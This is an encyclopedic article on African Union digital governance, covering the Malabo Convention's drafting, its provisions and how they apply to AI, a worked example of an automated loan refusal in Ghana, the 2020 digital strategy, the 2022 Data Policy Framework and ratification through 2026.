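# African Union digital governance frameworks and continental AI policy

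## The Malabo Convention of 2014 and how the African Union makes rules

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states with headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) builds on earlier rules for digital technology. The oldest of these is a treaty, the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, better known as the Malabo Convention. The AU adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014.

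The Assembly of heads of state and government is the AU's highest organ and adopts treaties. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, endorses continental strategies and frameworks. The AU Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafts most continental policy. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, is a separate body. Agenda 2063 is the AU's long-term plan for the continent's development through 2063. No continental legislature votes on the rules. The Pan-African Parliament had only consultative and advisory powers when ministers reviewed the convention in May 2014, according to the African Union's *The Report, the Draft Legal Instruments and Recommendations* (2014).

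A state becomes a "state party", bound by a treaty, once it has ratified or acceded to it. Signing alone does not bind it. Benin signed the Malabo Convention in January 2015 but had not ratified it by July 2024, when the African Union (2024) updated its status list. Angola never signed but is a party because it deposited its instrument in 2020. The AU also expects member states to follow the strategies and frameworks that its organs endorse, but a state that ignores one breaks no treaty obligation.

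### From Johannesburg to Malabo

*The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity* (Orji, 2018) traces the treaty to a meeting of the AU's communications ministers in Johannesburg on 5 November 2009. In their Oliver Tambo Declaration, the ministers directed the AU to work with the UN Economic Commission for Africa to write a convention on electronic transactions, cyber security and personal data. They wanted member states to adopt it by 2012.

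The first draft, which the African Union (2011) produced with the UN commission, was already as broad as the final treaty. It also contained most of the clauses that later caused trouble, including offences of racist abuse and genocide denial and a power for investigating judges to have communications intercepted in real time. The final treaty dropped the draft's proposed Consultative Committee on Cyber Security. The Executive Council would have elected eleven experts to the committee, and national authorities would have reported to it at least once a year.

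AU experts approved a version in September 2012, and the Executive Council did so in January 2013. Opposition grew that year, much of it in Kenya. CIPIT, the intellectual property and technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, started a petition and wrote an open letter to Kenya's parliament, with support from Google and the Nairobi technology hubs iLabAfrica and iHub (ITWeb Africa, *Kenyan bid to stop 'flawed' AU cybersecurity convention*). Kenyans had a particular reason to worry, because their 2010 constitution makes any ratified treaty part of Kenyan law. *A Report of the Online Debate on Africa Union Convention on Cybersecurity* (Githaiga, 2013) therefore called the convention "more like a Bill of Parliament".

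Githaiga compiled that report for the Kenya ICT Action Network after a week of discussion on Kenyan and Ugandan mailing lists in November 2013. Participants asked how a data protection authority could be independent if the government paid for it, and what "prerogatives of the State" data protection had to respect. They wanted the offence of spreading racist material to require intent. Some complained that drafters had copied clauses from richer countries' laws. One contributor, however, thought a binding treaty might finally push idle regulators into enforcing the law, and the report's closing remarks favoured adding safeguards over rejecting the text.

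AU officials met the critics in December 2013 and agreed to examine their comments. The vote planned for January 2014 did not take place, because of both technical delays and the opposition, according to ITWeb Africa's *Adoption of 'flawed' AU cybersecurity convention postponed*. In May, justice ministers and their experts from 38 states approved a rewritten text and seven other legal instruments. The AU did not release the new text before the summit, so the digital-rights organisation Access Now could only restate objections to the old draft in *Africa moves towards a common cyber security legal framework* (2014), published between the ministers' meeting and the summit. The Assembly adopted the convention on 27 June 2014.

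### Trade, privacy and crime in one treaty

The convention that the African Union (2014) adopted has three substantive chapters. *Continental Cyber Security Policymaking* (Sambuli, Ifeanyi-Ajufo and colleagues, 2023) calls it the only convention in the world to combine cyber security, cybercrime, electronic transactions and data protection.

Chapter I (Articles 2 to 7) covers electronic transactions. States parties must let people trade online freely, with exceptions for gambling, legal representation and the work of notaries. Sellers have to identify themselves and state their prices, and marketers need a person's prior consent. Electronic documents carry the same weight in evidence as paper ones if a court can identify the author and the document's integrity is secure. Participants in the roundtable that Sambuli and colleagues summarise pointed out that the drafters had government services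 in mind and did not foresee the mobile-money and financial technology companies that now dominate digital finance in Africa.

Chapter II (Articles 8 to 23) is a data protection code, much of it close to European law. Its duties fall mainly on the "data controller", the person or body that decides to collect and process personal data and determines the purposes. Chapter III (Articles 24 to 31) covers cyber security and cybercrime. States parties must write a national cyber security policy, identify critical infrastructure and encourage the creation of incident response teams. They must also criminalise a long list of acts, from unauthorised access to computers to the distribution of child pornography, and give courts powers to search and intercept.

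### The provisions that reach AI

The convention does not mention AI. It applies to AI systems that process personal data, count as technology products, or generate certain images, but in most of these cases, applying it means interpreting language that the drafters wrote for databases.

Article 13 requires a controller to have a person's consent to process their personal data, unless the processing is necessary for a legal obligation, a public-interest task or the exercise of official authority, a contract with that person, or the protection of their vital interests or fundamental rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows processing for the controller's own "legitimate interests", a ground that AI developers in Europe can try to rely on when they train models on personal data. The convention has no such ground, so a company that scraped personal data from the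 web to train a model would struggle to justify doing so if a state party's law followed Article 13 to the letter. The article also bars further processing that is incompatible with the original purpose, which could restrict the reuse of customer records as training data.

Ordinary processing requires only a declaration to the national data protection authority. Article 10(4) requires the authority's prior authorisation for processing that involves biometric data, genetic information and health research, criminal records, or a national identification number. Face recognition and voice identification would normally fall under this rule. Article 10(6) lists what an application must contain, and the list is dated: the controller must describe the purpose, the data, the recipients and the security measures, but not the system's error rates or how it arrives at a result. Article 10(5) provides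 a separate route for processing on behalf of government, including police and security work, through a law or regulation enacted after the authority has given its advice. The convention does not settle which route a police face-recognition system must take.

Article 14(5) is the provision closest to present debates about AI. It bans decisions that have legal effects on a person, or significantly affect them, if the decisions are "based solely on automated processing" meant to evaluate personal aspects of that person. The wording follows Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but the directive had exceptions and the Malabo Convention states none. The directive's successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, also has exceptions. It permits such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR also provides safeguards, which in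 the contract and consent cases include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. The Convention states no such right. Read literally, it is stricter than European law about when these decisions are allowed, but it offers less help to someone already subject to one.

There is also some doubt about whether the ban covers all personal data. The article containing it has a heading that suggests it covers only sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, and a defendant could argue that the heading limits the ban. This argument seems weak, because the ban's wording contains no such limit and the article's next paragraph plainly concerns personal data in general.

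Article 14(6) governs transfers of personal data outside the AU. A controller may not send personal data to a non-member state unless that state ensures "an adequate level of protection". Access Now's *African Union adopts framework on cyber security and data protection* objects that the convention has no criteria for adequacy. Alternatively, the controller can ask the national authority to authorise the transfer. Read literally, the clause lifts the prohibition once the controller *requests* authorisation, but Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* takes it to require approval before the transfer, and Article 12 does list the authorisation of cross-border transfers among the authority's tasks. Because the rule depends on whether the receiving state belongs to the AU, not on whether it is party to the convention, Article 14(6)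 does not restrict transfers to an AU member with no data protection law. The AU took up data transfers again in its Data Policy Framework of 2022.

The convention depends heavily on data protection authorities, which Article 11 obliges each state party to establish, fund and keep independent. An authority's members may not belong to the government, run a business or own shares in technology companies, and they take no instructions from anyone. Access Now welcomed these restrictions but wanted rules on how states select the members. Under Article 12, the authority may audit processing, issue warnings, withdraw authorisations and impose fines. In an emergency it may stop the processing altogether, and this power would extend to an AI system that processes personal data.

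Two provisions outside the data protection chapter could also apply to AI. Article 29(1)(g) commits states to make vendors of information technology products submit their products to independent experts for "vulnerability and safety guarantee assessments" and tell consumers about any flaws found. CIPIT had objected that the equivalent clause in the draft would slow electronic commerce. An AI model that a company sells is arguably such a product, and a flaw that let attackers extract private data from it would be a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It is much more doubtful that "safety" covers discriminatory outputs or dangerous capabilities, because the clause sits in a list of attacks on computer systems. The definition of child pornography in Article 1 applies more clearly. It expressly includes computer-generated images, so it covers images from generative AI even though the drafters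 were thinking of older tools.

### An automated loan refusal in Ghana

Suppose a lender in Accra offers small loans through a phone app. The app reads an applicant's mobile-money history, call records and contact list. Software turns these into a score and automatically refuses anyone below a threshold. The lender stores the data on a server outside Africa.

International law obliges Ghana, as a state party, to perform the treaty in good faith, but the treaty does not bind the lender directly. Orji explains that English-speaking AU members generally follow a "dualist" tradition, in which a treaty has no domestic force until parliament enacts it, and he cites section 75 of Ghana's constitution as an example (Kenya is an exception, as the 2013 debate showed). French-speaking states are mostly "monist". In Senegal, also a party, a published treaty ranks above statute provided the other parties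 apply it, so a Senegalese court could conceivably apply the ban on automated decisions directly. A Ghanaian court would look for a Ghanaian statute, so the lender's duties come from the Data Protection Act of 2012, passed two years before the convention, and from later legislation.

If Ghanaian law simply copied the convention, the case would run roughly as follows. Article 9 covers the lender because it processes personal data in the territory of a state party. Under Article 13, the lender could rely on consent or on needing the data for steps an applicant requests before entering a contract. The mobile-money history fits the second ground fairly easily, but the contact list does not, because it holds the names and numbers of people who have neither applied nor agreed to anything. An authority might well call its collection excessive. Article 16 requires the lender to tell applicants, by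 the time it collects their data, who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and whether it plans to send them abroad.

The lender must also declare its processing to the authority. If the app asks for a national identity number or checks a selfie against an identity photograph, a declaration is not enough, and Article 10(4) requires the lender to get authorisation first. The convention leaves the deadline for the authority's answer to be set elsewhere, presumably in national law. Article 29(2)(e) requires states to make it a crime to process data without these formalities, even through negligence, and Ghana again chooses the penalty.

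If the lender refuses the loan, Article 14(5) applies when the refusal affects the applicant significantly. This is easier to accept for a trader who needs to buy stock than for someone seeking a week's credit. The ban has no exception for consent, so the lender would have to involve a person in the decision even if the applicant had agreed to automated processing. An employee who approves hundreds of refusals an hour without opening a file exercises little judgment, but the convention has no test for how much that person must do, which leaves the question to national law or the authority. Article 17 entitles the applicant to information that would allow him or her to "evaluate and object to the processing". This could be read, generously, as a right to learn which factors lowered the score.

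Article 14(6) applies because the server is outside the African Union. Ghana would need to decide who judges whether the host country's protection is adequate, and by what standard. Without a finding of adequacy, the lender would have to apply for authorisation. The restriction would not apply to a server in another AU state. If the lender ignored these requirements, the authority could warn it, order it to stop and, after a hearing, fine it an amount that Ghanaian law would have to set.

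### Enforcement

The example depends on national legislation at almost every step, and the AU has few ways to make states pass it. The convention has been in force since 8 June 2023, according to CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, but it created no court, inspectorate or penalty for a state party that does nothing. Under Article 32, the chairperson of the AU Commission reports to the Assembly on establishing a monitoring mechanism, which would report to the Executive Council on each state's progress. Most of the mechanism's tasks come almost word for word from the 2011 draft, but the convention omits the draft's elected experts and yearly national reports.

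Under Article 34, states parties settle disputes by direct negotiation or, if that fails, by mediation, conciliation or other peaceful means they agree on. Individuals have no complaint procedure. CIPIT adds that the convention lacks rules on jurisdiction and extradition, so two states might prosecute the same cross-border offence on different principles, or neither might prosecute it.

Orji sees a way around this through human rights law. A state's failure to legislate might contribute to a violation of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the victim could then complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, or to the African Court if the state has accepted such cases. He points to the Commission's decision against Nigeria over oil pollution in Ogoniland, which held the government responsible for failing to protect people from harm caused by others. This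 may work for cybercrime with grave consequences, but it would be difficult for the loan applicant in Accra because the Charter contains no explicit right to privacy.

### Speech offences and interception

Weak enforcement is one worry about the convention, but eager enforcement of some provisions is another. Article 29(3) requires states to criminalise insults made through a computer system against people because of their race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin, religion or political opinion. It also covers racist or xenophobic material, and the deliberate denial, approval or justification of genocide or crimes against humanity. Article 1 limits racism and xenophobia to material that advocates, encourages or incites hatred, discrimination or violence, but the convention does not define "insult". Access Now argues that the clause therefore punishes speech on a subjective standard.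 Political opinion was not on the list in the 2011 draft and was added despite the objections raised during drafting. It is the part of the clause that a government could most easily use against its critics.

The power to intercept communications hardly changed from the draft. The draft allowed an investigating judge to collect the content of communications in real time "where the imperatives of the information so dictate", a phrase that critics singled out in 2013. Article 31(3)(e) now reads "where information needs so require", which is no clearer. The judge may also compel service providers to help. Under the preceding paragraph, an order to preserve stored data lasts at most two years, but real-time interception has no time limit and is not restricted to serious offences. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 allows content to be intercepted only for serious offences,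 which each state defines.

Under Article 25(3), however, a state's cyber security measures may not infringe rights protected by its constitution or international conventions, including freedom of expression, privacy and a fair hearing. The clause comes before the criminal provisions, in the section on national security measures, but it should also cover the speech offences and interception because Article 25 deals with cybercrime legislation. Orji considers it similar to the safeguard in the Council of Europe treaty. A 2014 analysis in The Zimbabwean was less positive, on the grounds that the convention lets states act as they deem necessary or appropriate, sets no minimum standard for their laws and does not require strong judicial oversight.

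Experience with similar laws gives the sceptics some support. Media Defence's *Trends in Africa* describes how Nigerian authorities accused five bloggers of cyberstalking in the first year of the country's Cybercrime Act of 2015, after they had criticised politicians and businesspeople. The case shows how governments use vague offences, but not the effects of the Malabo Convention, which Nigeria was not implementing. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) lists Nigeria among the states that have yet to ratify it. The case also shows that a rights guarantee can be effective when a court enforces it. In 2020 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional community, found the Act's section on offensive and false messages incompatible with the African Charter and ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend it. Article 25(3) of the convention refers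 to the same charter, but a person who wants to rely on it must first find a court with jurisdiction.

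## The digital strategy of 2020 and the data framework of 2022

The Malabo Convention was still short of the fifteen ratifications it needed when the AU turned to a broader plan for the continent's digital economy. The Executive Council endorsed the *Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)* in February 2020, so it is not binding. The AU Commission wrote the strategy with AUDA-NEPAD, the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), the World Bank, Smart Africa (an alliance of African governments for digital policy) and several other bodies. Member states amended the draft before validating it.

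The 2020 strategy's central aim is a digital single market by 2030, in which people and businesses can use and sell online services across African borders. This would complement the AU's African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). The strategy has four "foundation pillars": policy and regulation, infrastructure, skills, and innovation and entrepreneurship. It also covers six priority sectors (industry, trade and finance, government, education, health and agriculture) and five cross-cutting themes (digital content, digital identity, emerging technologies, cyber security and data protection, and research). AI comes under emerging technologies.

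The strategy called for the Malabo Convention to enter into force by 2020, but this happened in 2023. Online courses were to teach basic digital skills to 100 million Africans a year by 2021 and 300 million a year by 2025. By 2030, 99.9% of people should have a digital legal identity, and everyone should have a connection of at least 6 megabits per second through an African-made device costing no more than $100. African companies should develop and host at least 30% of the basic services and content that people use. The AU also wants data to cost no more than one US cent per megabyte. This is a surprisingly high limit, since at $10 per gigabyte, an hour at the target speed could cost about $27.

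The final text of the strategy has no overall financing target. The African Union's *Draft Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)*, which is still on the AU's website, set a target of an additional $20 billion from 2020 to 2025, growing to $50 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. These figures are not AU policy, because neither the objectives nor the financing chapter of the final version contains them. The final objectives mention a "digital sovereignty fund" of unspecified size, and the financing chapter lists instruments such as loan guarantees, seed money and a trust fund.

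### AI and data in the strategy

The section on emerging technologies treats AI alongside blockchain, 3D printing and internet-connected devices. It describes AI as the ability of computers to do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating and making decisions. It predicts great prosperity from these technologies, but warns that they could also "disrupt our economies and destroy lives over generations". It also calls emerging technologies in Africa "unregulated". This was an exaggeration even in 2020, because national data protection laws such as Ghana's already applied to any AI system that processed personal data.

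The AU recommends regulations that specify outcomes and that governments can revise quickly, along with "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wants research and public debate on the ethics of new technologies, based on human rights. The request for an AI strategy appears in a recommendation about radio spectrum, which asks for policies "including the development of a 5G and AI strategy". The Continental AI Strategy followed four years later.

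The AU's requests about data are more concrete. It asked states to ratify the Malabo Convention, pass laws in line with it and set up data protection authorities faster. It also wanted to make the convention consistent with the GDPR and the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108, so that African companies could compete abroad. This would have meant changing the Malabo Convention, which was not yet in force.

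The AU favoured restrictions on where data is stored. The infrastructure chapter predicts that it will soon be necessary "to ensure localization of all personal data of Africa's citizens", and the cyber security chapter calls for a law on data localisation, which would require data to be stored or processed inside a country. The final text also says that data for online public services should be "hosted by countries in Africa", a requirement added during revision; the draft had asked only that such data be openly available. The final text supports the free flow of non-personal data. It is not clear whether personal data should stay in Africa or in the citizen's own country. A single African market could operate under a continental rule, but 55 national storage requirements would break it up.

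### From a recommendation to the Data Policy Framework

The strategy recommended a continental framework on data policy. The decision that endorsed the strategy, EX.CL/Dec.1074(XXXVI), required the AU Commission to prepare one and submit it to communications ministers in 2021. The German development agency GIZ and the think tank Research ICT Africa provided money and technical help, and the Commission held a public consultation online. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2022 by decision EX.CL/Dec.1144(XL). The AU published it on 28 July 2022, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union publishes the AU Data Policy Framework* (2022).

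The *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) covers industrial, public and other non-personal data as well as the personal data that the Malabo Convention protects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* is a reference guide to the framework's six parts.

The first part of the framework sets out principles, including cooperation, fairness, trust and sovereignty. Member states "shall" exchange data and remove legal barriers to its movement within Africa, subject to security, human rights and data protection. The drafters describe the framework as guidance for states to adapt to their own conditions, although "shall" sounds mandatory.

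The second part deals with categories of data. Data protection authorities should tell companies how to distinguish personal from non-personal data, and laws should use the same categories throughout. AI developers need this distinction because consent and transfer rules may apply to one dataset and not to another. The framework also notes that better mathematics and faster computers may make it possible to identify people in data that once seemed anonymous, which would make that data personal.

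The third and longest part of the framework covers the conditions for creating value from data. They include broadband, cloud services, digital identity, trustworthy institutions, and competition, trade and tax laws that do not contradict one another. The framework cautions that where many people cannot read, clicking a button beside a long legal text may not amount to informed consent. It suggests exploring data trusts, in which a trustee with a legal duty to the people concerned manages data on their behalf.

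The fourth part, on data governance, covers control of data, processing, access, security and transfers across borders. Under the fifth, on regional and international cooperation, states should ratify the Malabo Convention, add protocols to update it, negotiate on data within AfCFTA, and give African courts explicit powers over cross-border data disputes.

The sixth part divides implementation into five overlapping phases, from adoption to international collaboration. The most important phase is "domestication", in which each state writes its own laws, sets up regulators and finds the money. The AU Commission and regional bodies monitor progress and provide technical assistance. The phases have no deadlines, and the drafters left priorities to a later action plan, which the Commission was to write with regional institutions.

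### Sovereignty without strict localisation

The 2022 framework distinguishes data sovereignty from data localisation, which governments often justify as a matter of sovereignty. It describes data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in or passing through its national internet infrastructure. To exercise that control, a state needs laws, regulators able to enforce them, and agreements with other states that provide a remedy when someone breaks the rules. A state can therefore exercise sovereignty over data that leaves the country, for example by allowing transfers only to places with sufficient safeguards.

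The AU Data Policy Framework treats data localisation as one possible policy and says a government should weigh its drawbacks against its benefits. It questions the main security argument for localisation because data security depends on rules, encryption and access controls, not on where the servers are. It says states that keep data at home for security may "erroneously" call this sovereignty when it is protectionism.

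They also see considerable drawbacks. Some African countries have far less data-centre capacity than strict localisation would require. A company that has to keep a duplicate at home pays for storage twice. Requiring all data to stay in the country, rather than just a copy, makes it more vulnerable to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. Barriers between countries also undermine the single market, which small economies need to reach a useful scale.

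The framework affirms that states may make data rules that suit their own interests, and it does not reject localisation altogether. It gives Nigeria's requirements for some financial data and Australia's for some health data as examples of narrower rules. Under the framework, a government that wants such a rule should specify the data it covers, assess the risks, including harm to human rights, and consult civil society. IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023) reports that Mercy King'ori of the Future of Privacy Forum reads this as advice against stringent localisation.

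The economic part of this reasoning is stronger than the legal part. The framework's section on transfers gives a second definition of data sovereignty, in which data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. If that is right, storing data at home is the most direct way to gain authority over it. The framework says only that modern data flows challenge the concept. A government might add that a foreign court can order a cloud company to hand over African data held in the court's own country, whatever African law provides. Encryption and treaties reduce that risk but do not remove it. The security argument also needs qualifying. If location does not matter for security, local storage is not dangerous in itself, and the danger must come from poorly protected facilities or from having no backup elsewhere.

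Limited capacity tends to push governments towards the AU's position in any case. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* summarises a forum at which Vincent Olatunji, head of Nigeria's data protection commission, argued that full localisation was not practical, although Nigeria localises some data. At the same forum, Souhila Amazouz, the AU official who coordinated the team behind the framework, spoke of plans for regional data centres. These could keep data in Africa without requiring every country to build enough capacity of its own.

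The AU has therefore endorsed two policies that differ on data localisation. A minister who wants a localisation law can cite the 2020 strategy, but an opponent who cites the 2022 framework has the better case, because the framework is later and gives its reasons.

The Malabo Convention is closer to the framework, since it requires adequate protection when personal data leaves the AU but does not require local storage. The framework places such conditional rules between the open American approach, which relies largely on industry standards, and the Chinese and Russian approach, which relies on government approval and localisation. It leaves the choice to each state but presents the conditional model as a better balance between protection and openness. To address two gaps in the treaty, it recommends that states agree on common criteria for adequacy and set reciprocal minimum standards for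 transfers, including those between African countries. If Ghana adopted such standards, the lender in Accra could no longer avoid the question of adequacy by renting a server in an AU state with no data protection law.

### Data for training AI

The framework's discussion of AI is mostly about the supply of data. It warns that data protection could become too restrictive and calls on states to limit restrictions on "low risk processing" that may become central to training AI, but it does not define low risk. It also recommends collecting as little personal data as possible, which is hard to reconcile with training on very large datasets. Regulators could do both by allowing the use of crop records or properly anonymised statistics while restricting scraped personal profiles, but the framework leaves that decision to them.

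Governments should publish data in open, machine-readable formats, starting with fields such as health and research. Open data could matter more to an African developer than to a large foreign company, because the drafters describe the local problem as a scarcity of data. People who produce little digital data are also missing from training sets, and systems trained without their data may discriminate against them.

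Much of the data useful to AI is non-personal, such as soil measurements or machine readings, and a company may claim it as property. The AU Data Policy Framework calls for copyright in a database to cover only a human author's original selection and arrangement, not the data itself. It also calls for intellectual property law to adapt to new technologies, for instance by "enabling AI to use data". It recommends that states use AfCFTA's competition rules to make supposedly proprietary non-personal data accessible to innovators. Foreign companies with more computing power could benefit most from this openness. The framework recognises the danger in general terms, warning that trade pressure may leave African countries with their data "both exploited and appropriated", but it offers no rule that would reserve the benefits of open data for local developers.

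A few companies tend to dominate data markets, because a company with many users collects more data and can use it to attract still more users. The African Union's Data Policy Framework addresses this through competition policy. Under its recommendations, a platform or cloud provider holding a dataset that others need to enter a market should have to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Customers should also be able to move their data, including non-personal data, from one cloud provider to another. These rights could give AI start-ups access to training data and some protection against dependence on a single supplier. The framework nevertheless cautions regulators against applying old competition rules mechanically, since a dominant platform may still offer useful services or give local companies a place to compete.

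The framework covers algorithms in less detail. It lists "algorithmic governance", intended to prevent discrimination, among the new tasks of regulators, and mentions transparency for certain essential algorithms. It also recommends that governments buy only from suppliers with ethical frameworks that respect human rights. This could be effective where the state is the largest customer for an AI system, but it would not apply to private lenders. The framework presents as a success a Kenyan example of such lending, in which data from M-Pesa, the mobile-money service, helped create credit profiles for small farmers who could not normally borrow from a bank. The trader in Accra was refused credit on the basis of the same kind of scoring. The framework has no counterpart to the Malabo Convention's ban on solely automated decisions and proposes no specific right to contest a score.

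### Progress by 2026

CIO Africa's *Africa's Digital Transformation Strategy At Midpoint* describes progress as "real and measurable, yet uneven", but progress in connectivity is hard to measure precisely. The strategy put internet penetration at 36%, or 473 million people, and expected another 300 million to come online by 2025. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum in Norway, a UNECA official put it at 38%, according to Digital Watch's *AU Open Forum at IGF 2025 highlights urgent need for action*. These figures come from different sources, and another chapter of the strategy gives the average as 20%. The increase would be 18 percentage points from that baseline but only two from 36%, which would be a very poor result. In either case, 38% is a long way from connecting everyone by 2030.

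Funding is also a problem, although the AU has no total of its own to measure it against. Private investors put about $45 billion into African technology companies in the ten years before the strategy. The framework cites an estimate that universal broadband alone would require an additional $100 billion over roughly the following decade.

The single market is also behind schedule. Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, told a symposium in New York in September 2025 that fragmented standards were creating "barriers instead of bridges" (The New Times, *AU warns fragmented policies stalling Africa’s digital future*). The Data Policy Framework was supposed to reduce this fragmentation.

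Regional bodies have also taken up data governance. The Economic Community of Central African States validated a regional framework in Brazzaville in October 2026, according to UNECA's *ECCAS validates regional data governance framework to advance digital integration* (2026). The 2022 framework makes these communities responsible for helping their members agree on common rules, since a state may find it easier to align its laws with a few neighbours than with the whole continent.

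The clearest successor so far is in health. On 22 October 2026, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the AU's public health agency, announced that member states had validated an African Continental Health Data Governance Framework. Its release, carried by allAfrica as *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), lists the Data Policy Framework, the Malabo Convention and the Digital Transformation Strategy among the instruments on which the health framework builds. The connection is also plausible in substance, because the 2022 framework left detailed sector rules for later but specifically mentioned health data, and called for any special rules to fit within general data governance.

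The health framework's proposed "federated" approach follows the same reasoning on sovereignty. Countries would share information securely across borders, for example to detect an outbreak, while each kept oversight of its own health data system. Africa CDC also wants common safeguards against privacy breaches and algorithmic bias as hospitals adopt AI. Member states have validated the framework, meaning that they agreed on the text with amendments. Africa CDC still has to finalise it and expects AU bodies to consider it in 2027.

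CIPESA, a digital-rights organisation based in Uganda, questioned whether endorsement of the Data Policy Framework would lead governments to act on it. It wrote that the more progressive recommendations may be "a bit too much of an ask" for the member states that shut down the internet during elections or use cybercrime and surveillance laws against critics. It thought national politics could be the biggest obstacle to implementation. Participants in the forum that Digital Watch summarises added more practical obstacles: weak institutions, too little hosting capacity and, in some countries, incomplete laws.

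The AU had anticipated part of this criticism. It expects states to carry out the framework progressively, according to their means, with technical assistance and training. It also lists steps that do not depend on wealth or technical skills, including independent regulators, public participation in making rules and ratification of the Malabo Convention. This is a reasonable answer for governments that lack engineers or money, but much less convincing for those that shut down the internet, because an independent regulator costs little to create but could rule against the government that created it. The framework's proposal to strengthen the role of regional courts goes further, since victims would not have to rely on their own government's regulator, but member states would first have to grant those courts the powers.

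## The Malabo Convention in force: ratification and calls for revision since 2023

The Digital Transformation Strategy and the Data Policy Framework urged states to ratify the Malabo Convention. Thirteen had joined by July 2022, when the AU published the framework. Under Article 36, the treaty enters into force thirty days after the fifteenth state deposits its instrument, the document formally agreeing to be bound. Côte d'Ivoire deposited the fourteenth in April 2023 and Mauritania the fifteenth on 9 May, as Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) reported. The convention took effect on 8 June 2023, almost nine years after the Assembly adopted it.

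The Malabo Convention was slow to enter into force but was not the slowest AU treaty to do so, judging by the dates in the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*. A charter on decentralisation that the AU adopted on the same day in 2014 took effect in January 2019. The AfCFTA agreement needed 22 ratifications and entered into force after 14 months. The treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone took thirteen years, although it needed 28 ratifications. Most ratifications of the Malabo Convention were deposited late. The African Union's July 2024 status list shows only three deposits before 2019, by Senegal, Mauritius and Guinea, and ten from 2019 to 2022.

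Chatham House says the treaty's structure makes it hard to ratify. African governments have generally passed separate laws on cyber security and data protection, and these laws differ on what counts as cybercrime and when the police may intercept communications. A government that wants to join must reconcile all of its laws in these areas with the treaty, and it cannot easily accept the data protection chapter without the cybercrime chapter.

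A University of Oxford commentary treats the absence of Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa as a sign that states lack the capacity to implement the convention. This is hard to believe, because these four have far more resources than Guinea and Togo, which both joined. More likely, they had less to gain. *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* (Otieno, 2025) describes how South Africa chose to develop its own laws, while Nigeria aligned much of its practice with the convention without ratifying it.

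### Membership by 2026

São Tomé and Príncipe joined in February 2024, and the convention had 16 parties when the AU updated its list that July. Another 13 states had signed without ratifying, including South Africa, which signed in February 2023, and Nigeria, which signed in January 2024. The remaining 26 had done neither, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Egypt, Morocco and Equatorial Guinea, which hosted the Malabo summit.

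Chatham House still counted 16 parties in October 2025. The AU's treaty index does not show whether any state has joined since then, because the AU last updated its entry for the convention in May 2020, although it updated its entries for several other treaties in June 2026. The convention's entry also has no date of entry into force.

The low number of ratifications has raised different concerns. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) warned that member states may struggle to develop a coherent cyber security agenda without wider ratification. Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, is more concerned about government surveillance. allAfrica's *Gambia* reports that she urged states to ratify the convention and called it "a shield for citizens against digital oppression". That description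 fits the convention's data protection chapter, but not its loosely worded power to intercept communications.

### Kenya's unfinished accession

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Kenya was the centre of opposition to the draft in 2013, and CIPIT continued to oppose the final text. The Cabinet nevertheless approved accession in 2025, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked for public submissions that year. Naliaka (2026) reported in September, in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, that the National Assembly had not yet approved the agreement.

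Part of the reason is a common belief that Kenyan law is already more modern or robust than the convention. Otieno finds that Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 and Data Protection Act of 2019 both overlap substantially with the treaty. He expects accession to require amendments to fill gaps, and warns that careless drafting could weaken constitutional rights to privacy and free expression.

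Mzalendo Trust, which monitors Kenya's parliament, and Oxfam Kenya commissioned a policy brief that answers the sceptics. The brief calls the convention a "missing link" and lists three gaps: no AI regulation, no mechanisms for cross-border enforcement and no safeguards for rights. Naliaka's summary does not make clear whether these gaps are in Kenyan law or in the convention. The convention does not mention AI, so it would do little about the first gap if the gaps are in Kenyan law. If they are in the convention, the sceptics seem to have a point, and the brief replies that ratification would give Kenya "a seat at the table" to propose amendments.

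The brief recommends that Kenya attach an interpretative declaration affirming its sovereignty over national-security data. Such a declaration states how a country understands a treaty. It might reassure members of parliament, but security agencies could also cite it to resist the data protection rules. The brief also recommends that parliament hold the public consultation the constitution requires, and that the data protection commissioner keep a share of fines and registration fees. Keeping this money would make the commissioner less dependent on the treasury, which could help whether or not Kenya joins the convention.

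### How states could amend the convention

Article 37 allows any state party to propose an amendment, which the Assembly then adopts, so the brief is right that Kenya cannot propose one as a non-party. But it may overstate what Kenya would gain by joining. Kenya already sits in the Assembly, where it can argue for or against an amendment, and it could ask a party such as Rwanda to submit a text.

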